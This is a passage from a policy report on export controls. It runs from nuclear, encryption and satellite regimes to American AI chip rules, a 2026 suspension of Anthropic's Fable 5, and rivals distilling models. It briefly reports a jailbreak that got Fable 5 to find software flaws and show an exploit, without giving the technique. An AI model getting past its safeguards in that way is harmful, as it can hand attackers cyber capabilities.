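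Seven nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975. France at first objected that special limits on sales to unstable countries were politically dangerous, but joined after Kissinger gave it assurances. The talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and is the largest multilateral export control regime (Reitmann 2025). Members are expected to refuse nuclear trade with governments that do not accept inspections. They are especially careful about exporting plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because those plants can make the explosive material for a bomb.

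In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The suppliers' rules deserve some of the credit, and several features help explain why they have lasted:

- The United States and the Soviet Union both feared the spread of the bomb, so the two biggest rivals of the Cold War were on the same side of this fence.
- A country that accepted inspections could still buy reactors and fuel. CoCom offered the Soviet Union nothing for good behaviour.
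- The general principles of a bomb are public, but the explosive material takes large, specialised plants to make. Suppliers and inspectors can watch for those.
- The plants that suppliers refuse to sell are a small business, so refusing costs them little.

Most countries may never have wanted a bomb, and many relied on American protection instead, so the fact that only nine have one doesn't show how many the rules stopped. The rules have also had gaps and exceptions. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked in the Netherlands, took designs for enrichment machines home to Pakistan, which tested a bomb in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main condition, largely because the United States wanted India as a partner.

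The nuclear suppliers' rules have so far lasted only about seven years longer than CoCom did, but unlike CoCom, they survived the end of the Cold War. CoCom was aimed at one bloc and lost its purpose when that bloc collapsed, whereas the nuclear rules applied to any country that might build a bomb.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years, but it would need about ten billion trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

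American law classed strong encryption as a munition. In the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995, a French researcher used spare computer time to break a message encrypted with the export version in eight days.

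By then the United States had little lead to protect. Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, had published a method in 1976 that lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, his supporters later published PGP's code in book form, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

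*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that US export controls on encryption failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review.

Export controls on encryption did fail if the aim was to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and serious criminals. But most people use whatever comes with their software, so weak export versions probably kept a good deal of ordinary foreign traffic readable for some years longer. That may have been worth a lot to American intelligence agencies, but only they could say how much, and they have not.

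The harms are easier to see. American companies had to sell foreigners a worse product while competitors abroad could offer a better one. The weak keys also remained a security risk after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-strength keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. American companies helped investigate the crash, and a congressional inquiry later accused them of giving China knowledge it could use to improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999. Manufacturers then needed a State Department licence to export even minor parts or to discuss technical details with foreign customers, including those in allied countries.

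No ally adopted the same rule. European companies that avoided American parts could sell to anyone their own governments allowed. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space built a satellite that it advertised as free of American parts, and China launched it in 2007. The rule stopped Chinese rockets from launching American satellites, but China could still buy European ones.

Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Merton reports a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Merton's series begins four years before the rule took effect, so it includes any losses from earlier causes. Their 2005 figures also differ, which suggests that they measure market share differently, for example by revenue in one case and orders in the other.

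Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the rule. European manufacturers were merging and becoming stronger in those years. Buyers also ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so each contract could shift a country's share of orders by about five percentage points. Customers' efforts to avoid American parts are good evidence that American companies lost some sales because of the rule. It is much harder to attribute all 22 points of the smaller decline to the rule, let alone all 48 points of the larger one.

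In 2013 Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list, and in November 2014 most commercial ones returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls, though the ban on exports to China stayed. Merton writes that the American share recovered to about 50%, but credits policies that encouraged private space companies rather than the change in export rules.

Buyers may look for another supplier even when nobody has refused them anything. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone drove the European Union to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. National pride and military planning were surely reasons too,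 but even Europe, an ally, did not want to depend on American goodwill.

### Comparing the four regimes

The nuclear case takes two rows because the United States first acted alone and later worked with other suppliers.

| Regime | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Unity of allies | Cost to the United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Seventeen members, plus neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland | Moderate for finished goods, hard for the skill of making them | Agreed on weapons, divided on industrial goods | Some lost sales and several quarrels | Perhaps a few years' delay in military electronics |
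| McMahon Act, 1947–1958 | One at first, two from 1949 | Hard, but Britain had trained people | None, since the act shut allies out | A close ally repeated American work | Britain had a bomb within six years |
| Nuclear suppliers, since 1975 | Seven at first, now 48 | Hard, because it takes large plants | Strong, and it included the Soviet Union | Small | Still in force, with nine nuclear states |
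| Encryption rules, to 2000 | Anyone with a computer and the published methods | Very easy | Weak | Weaker products abroad, and security flaws years later | Largely abandoned |
| Satellite rules, 1999–2014 | Several, mainly American and European | Hard | None | Lost market share, by a disputed amount | Partly reversed |

Denial lasted longest where the countries able to supply the technology all had a reason to withhold it. The American rule failed to keep satellites from China, even though they are very hard to build, because China could buy them from Europe. Controls could work even with many suppliers, as 48 countries now follow the nuclear guidelines. They failed when a capable supplier did not follow them. European satellite makers and the volunteers who scanned the encryption code were never bound by the American rules, while French machine-tool firms broke CoCom rules that their own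 government had accepted.

Four regimes are too few to establish this. Even if each of the four conditions in the table could only be high or low, there would be sixteen combinations, and the table covers at most five. Some entries are also judgements made by people who already know how each regime ended. The cost to the leader is partly a result of failure rather than a cause, because companies lose more sales when buyers can go elsewhere. All the regimes also had the same leader, so they don't show whether a country with fewer allies or less money would have managed as well.

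The two nuclear rows make the best comparison because they concern the same technology. A ban by one country failed to stop Britain, while an agreement among suppliers that offered help in return has coincided with fifty years of slow proliferation. But the targeted countries were very different. Britain had money, industry and scientists who had already helped to build a bomb, and few of the countries that the later rules restrained had all three.

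## What have controls on AI chips and models done so far?

The United States could not keep satellites from China because European firms also made them. Advanced AI chips looked easier to withhold because only a few companies can carry out each main step of production, and all of them are in the United States or places friendly to it.

### Four steps and their suppliers

| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese alternative | What the United States tries to stop |
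|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei | Sales of the best finished chips |
| Lithography (printing circuits on silicon) | ASML | Older ASML machines | Sales of the best machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung | SMIC | Production of AI chips for Chinese designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | Sales of the memory, alone or with a chip |

China's weakness in lithography makes the other steps harder. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while its older ones use light of 193 nanometres. A factory with only the older machines can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, probably used this method to make an advanced processor that Huawei put in a phone in 2023.

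Memory matters because a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips beside the processor to shorten the wait. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that this memory is in short supply even for American buyers.

Most of these companies are foreign, so Washington needs a way to control their exports. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC must comply because its factories are full of American tools. With ASML, Washington has relied more on persuading the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

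### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

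The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test, and also covered Chinese companies' purchases outside China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about a seventh of the processing power of the H100, then its best chip, but could move data to and from memory faster. That made it poor for training models but good for running them.

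In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. By then Chinese firms had been stockpiling memory for months.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The first required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. It came shortly after TSMC discovered that a part it had made for another Chinese chip designer matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. The second, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

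In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for H20 exports and was not expected to grant them. That summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue.

### From a ban to a taxed sale

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now judge each licence application for such chips instead of presuming they would refuse it.

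The regulators measure processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the 2023 rules, a score of 4,800 was enough to trigger the presumption of refusal. The January rule allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and moves 6,000, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit products already on sale.

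An exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders, and that China will get no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have received. An independent laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter the United States for testing, and Trump did call the payment a tariff.

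The payment resembles the licence fee that an incumbent charges a newcomer. But Nvidia's shareholders and the Treasury share the income, while the whole country bears any military harm from a stronger China. The 25% share is therefore a measure of what the government could collect, and is little help in judging whether the sale was worth the risk.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips legally could smuggle them in or rent them abroad. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as the H100, they had roughly the processing power of 940,000 H20s, about as many as analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally in China that year. The range of the smuggling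 estimate is so wide that this comparison mostly shows that smuggling could have mattered.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with banned Nvidia chips were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. In the 1820s insurers charged 30 to 40% to cover machinery smuggled out of Britain, so the modern ban seems to have added slightly more to buyers' costs. A rich company could afford that premium, but it may have struggled to find enough chips for a large data centre.

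Prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the same day, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China.

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

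*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) uses New York Times reporting to describe how Megaspeed grew. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington banned sales to Chinese-owned firms everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

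Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for his customers' sales. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported. The senators did not learn how many chips had reached China, which McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, considers the most important question. McGuire also points out that the rules did not stop Chinese firms inside the United States from buying AI chips, so those firms did not need to smuggle them.

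### The November rule and the bills in Congress

Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that they could not have imported, for example by training a model in a Malaysian data centre. The US government restricted this on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping.

The rule took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million points of processing power. That is about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the cluster that DeepSeek reported using for V3. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among buildings. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips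 going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, issued the rule on remote access, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

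Congress wants to limit the president's freedom to loosen the rules again. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their AI processors are.
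- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China. It covers even ASML's older immersion machines, the best that China can still buy.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear power over renting.

On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so McGuire expects the measures to become law by the end of 2026.

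### Eighteen days without Fable

Until June 2026 the government had applied AI export controls almost entirely to chips. The Diffusion Rule had briefly listed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but nobody enforced it. On 9 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

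On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide, including from Americans.

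The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the government had learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House was also reportedly worried about China's access, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

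Anthropic replied that the jailbreak only got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, China already had the ability that this jailbreak exposed and the order withheld. The order would still have kept foreigners from whatever a better jailbreak might have uncovered.

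The letter relied on two provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department has often used such "is informed" letters to stop particular chip sales. They take effect immediately, and the government does not publish them.

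Lawyers doubted that the provisions reached that far. The second provision applies to a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. It was also unclear whether someone who types a question into a model receives an export, since the user gets an answer and the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a foreigner inside the United States receives a "deemed export" only when someone releases technology or source code to them, and that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

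The government could answer that questioning a model many times lets a rival train a copy on its answers. But software users can also reverse-engineer a program, with effort, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that Congress thought the department lacked this power. The export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes the best case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a powerful AI model has the mix of civilian and military uses they exist for. That seems a good argument for having such a power, but a weaker argument that the 2018 act had already granted it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

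The order was also open to other objections. The government did not restrict competing models with similar abilities, and it was already in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly welcomed the order. The government may therefore have been punishing the company as well as responding to a danger, though Amazon's report was real and the government dropped the controls once it was satisfied.

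R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only on goods an inspector can find, and that the order drew attention to the risk of depending on American AI. European critics called the order a "kill switch". Christakis (2026) responds in *The Anthropic episode* that it was probably a security measure, perhaps a misguided one, and that it was not aimed at Europe. But buyers may want an alternative even if they don't believe the threat is deliberate, as Galileo, Europe's rival to GPS, shows.

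On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to release its next model to selected partners first.

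Nobody has shown that the order kept anything from a hostile government, but within three weeks it made one company repair a product and accept more testing. The November rule then abolished the category for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, so the government has no published control on AI models and would need a new rule or another letter to restrict one.

### What American companies lost

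*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best study of American losses, covers the trade blacklist as a whole. It compares American companies that had Chinese customers on the blacklist with similar companies that had none. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected around the announcements, a combined loss of $130 billion. Afterwards, these companies borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on the blacklist, and the study found no sign that they replaced them with new partners at home or in friendly countries.

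The comparison is sensible, but it averages over many industries and includes blacklistings from before the chip rules. A maker of phone components that loses Huawei has permanently lost a large customer, whereas Nvidia had many other buyers waiting. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly in inventory it could no longer sell. Huang said that October that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Yet Nvidia's yearly revenue had risen from $27 billion to more than $130 billion in the two years after the first controls.

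Blocking chip sales to China will cost Nvidia more if the supply of chips ever catches up with demand. Equipment makers are already more exposed to export controls. ASML made about 14% of its machine sales in China in 2022 and about 41% in 2024, as Chinese factories bought the machines that the rules still allowed.

### How far behind is China in computing power?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. Its list covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies had reasons to hide their clusters. The estimate also counts clusters by location, so China's share leaves out computing power that Chinese firms rented in Malaysia or elsewhere abroad.

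Another approach is to estimate how much Chinese factories can make. In December 2025, McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI processing power as Nvidia that year and about 2% by 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. Such forecasts depend heavily on guesses about what share of SMIC's chips work. McGuire supports the controls, but Huawei's own published plans for its next chips also showed a widening gap.

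The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the start of 2026. If China had a fifth of America's computing power, then computing power may matter less than the designers of the controls assumed, or Chinese companies may have found other ways to keep up, such as using their chips more efficiently and studying published American work. A gap in computing power may also take years to show in models, because the H800s that Chinese firms bought legally in 2023 were still useful in 2025.

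### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Most leading American companies keep their models' weights private, while Chinese companies have released many of theirs, so anyone can download, run and alter those models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) asked in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* whether developers turned to open models when American policy made access to other AI less certain.

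Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub made personal copies, or forks, of projects related to language models around major American policy events. After the events, projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 more forks each per week, or about one every seven weeks, while projects associated with the United States gained 0.012 more. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited computing power. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models.

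Jin and colleagues write that the controls are "associated" with these changes, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The American projects serve as a comparison because the controls did not target the United States, but the two countries differed in other ways. Chinese companies were releasing strong models in the same years, and strong models attract forks with or without export controls. The Chinese government had also been promoting open-source software since well before 2022. Comparing the policy dates with randomly chosen dates would help, as would comparing Chinese projects that depend on restricted chips with those that do not. Forking a project also takes only one click, so a rise in forks may reflect curiosity more than lasting use.

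The explanation is still plausible. A company short of chips cannot easily serve millions of users from its own computers, but it can publish its weights and let others pay to run them. If that is part of why such companies publish their weights, American controls have helped spread capable models to everyone, including people Washington would prefer not to have them.

### China denies in turn

China has its own chokepoint. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and hard disks, and makes an even larger share of those magnets. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024, one day after the American rules on memory, it banned sales of both to the United States.

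In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, in reply to American tariffs. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for several days. In October China went much further and copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The announcement came ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

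Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side then suspended its new measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. China had won relief from an American control by imposing its own, which the Soviet Union never managed against CoCom. When American lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

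China's chokepoint on rare earths may not last much longer than America's on chips. Rare earths are common in the ground, and other countries avoid refining them more because it is dirty and unprofitable than because the methods are secret. They can build refineries in a few years if their governments pay. Each Chinese threat makes them more likely to do so, just as American controls encourage China to build its own chip factories.

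China has also limited its own companies' use of American chips. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers were turning H200s away. Beijing later let some large companies buy them. The officials feared dependence on a supplier that could cut China off. The limits gave Huawei a protected market but left Chinese AI developers with worse chips.

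### Time bought or substitutes built?

Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese developers complain about them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei has designed competitive processors but cannot get enough of them made, because SMIC lacks the best lithography machines and memory is scarce. Supporters argue that the controls, though late and leaky, have kept China's total computing power to a fraction of America's during the years when it mattered most. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Supporters expect stricter controls to work better.

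Opponents of the controls reply that China's chipmakers could never have won so many customers while Nvidia was free to sell to those customers. They can cite the rise in research spending and patents that Liu and colleagues found after the 2007 controls. Each partial ban also gave Chinese companies warning, and they used the time to stockpile chips, memory and machines.

China had been funding a chip industry since at least 2014, so Huawei and SMIC would probably have grown without the controls, though with fewer customers. Those who say the controls delay China and those who say they help its chipmakers can both be right, about different periods. So far the evidence for delay seems stronger, because Chinese factories still cannot meet Chinese demand for chips. There is much weaker evidence that the controls have delayed China's AI models.

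The two sides should expect different things in 2027. If computing power is the bottleneck, Chinese models will probably fall more than seven months behind once the deadline for rented data centres passes in February, and their developers will probably ration access or raise prices. If China is succeeding in replacing American chips, its developers will probably train leading models entirely on Chinese chips and buy few H200s even when both governments allow it. Huawei will probably also start selling in the five countries that now need American licences.

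Some results would be hard to interpret. If a Chinese model matched the best American one, that might be due more to training on the American model's answers than to Chinese chips. A low price for smuggled chips could mean that smuggling is easy or that Chinese buyers no longer need them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many chips reached China, the number that senators could not get in December.

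## How do leading AI companies hold back competitors?

Chinese developers who cannot get enough American chips can still learn from American models by buying their answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and charge for each answer. They can set conditions on how customers use the answers and stop serving a customer at any time. This gives them more control than a machine maker like Platt Brothers, which could not switch off a spinning machine after shipping it to Japan.

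### Contracts that forbid competition

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 bars customers, with some exceptions, from using the models' answers "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Google's terms for developers who use its Gemini models contain a similar ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further and forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic approves.

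Anthropic's clause covers more customers each time the company enters a new business. A software firm that used Claude to build a tool for bankers became a possible competitor when Anthropic released its own agents for financial services. Anthropic could hardly enforce the clause against all such firms without losing many business customers, but the wording lets it choose whom to enforce it against.

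OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both give customers ownership of the models' answers, so the ban on using those answers to compete depends on the contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would uphold such terms. Copyright protects work by human authors, so most of what a model writes isn't covered, and the company has little to license. Courts may also refuse to let a contract create something like a copyright where the law grants none. Henderson and Lemley think clauses against competition are even weaker than clauses against harmful uses. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or a court order to stop the use, and no such lawsuit has become well known since.

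A valid clause binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not bind a rival that buys answers through a reseller. The damages could also be small. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Read literally, they would let Anthropic recover little more than its rival had paid for the answers, though courts do not always enforce such limits when the breach was deliberate. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for lost profits against customers who break its restrictions, but it caps the total at a year's payments unless the customer was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct.

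Trade-secret law might reach further. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, suggests that a developer who recreates a competitor's training data from a model's answers may have acquired a trade secret by improper means. The leading companies would face an awkward question in court, because they trained their own models on public writing without the writers' consent. PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* reports that researchers think this asymmetry deserves scrutiny.

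For now, the clauses mainly give the companies grounds to suspend accounts. Anthropic can do so without going to court, as soon as it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the terms.

### Cutting off access

In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf made a coding tool that competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the reports were the main reason and that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

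OpenAI's purchase collapsed the following month. Another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Windsurf got Claude back. Anthropic is unlikely to have solved its computing shortage in a few weeks, so its decision probably depended on who the buyer was, as Kaplan had said. The block also sent some of Anthropic's business to Google, because Windsurf cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to help its users through the gap.

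On 1 August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code while preparing to release GPT-5, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI answered that companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for such tests, so the two companies disagreed mainly about what the engineers had been doing. Later that month they published safety tests of each other's models.

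Anthropic's third cut-off was the broadest. The company already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported places, wherever it operated. Washington applied a similar ownership test to its trade blacklist a few weeks later. Unlike the June 2026 order that shut down Fable, the September ban was Anthropic's own choice.

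Anthropic's main stated reason for banning Chinese-controlled companies was security, because the Chinese government can compel companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services. But it also warned that these customers could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies. The breadth of the ban suggests that security was a real motive, since a company worried only about competition would have barred AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned shops and banks. The ban also suited Anthropic's lobbying for strict export controls. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

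### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed the best-known version in 2015, for recognising images and speech. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the teacher assigns a photograph a 70% probability of showing a wolf, 25% a dog and 5% a fox, the student also learns that wolves look more like dogs than like foxes.

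Outsiders usually see only the text that a language model writes, so they use a simpler method. They send the teacher many questions about one skill, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They can also have their model attempt a task several times, use the teacher to score the attempts, and train their model further so that it is more likely to repeat the high-scoring ones.

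Leading companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, used larger Gemini models to train its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

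| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
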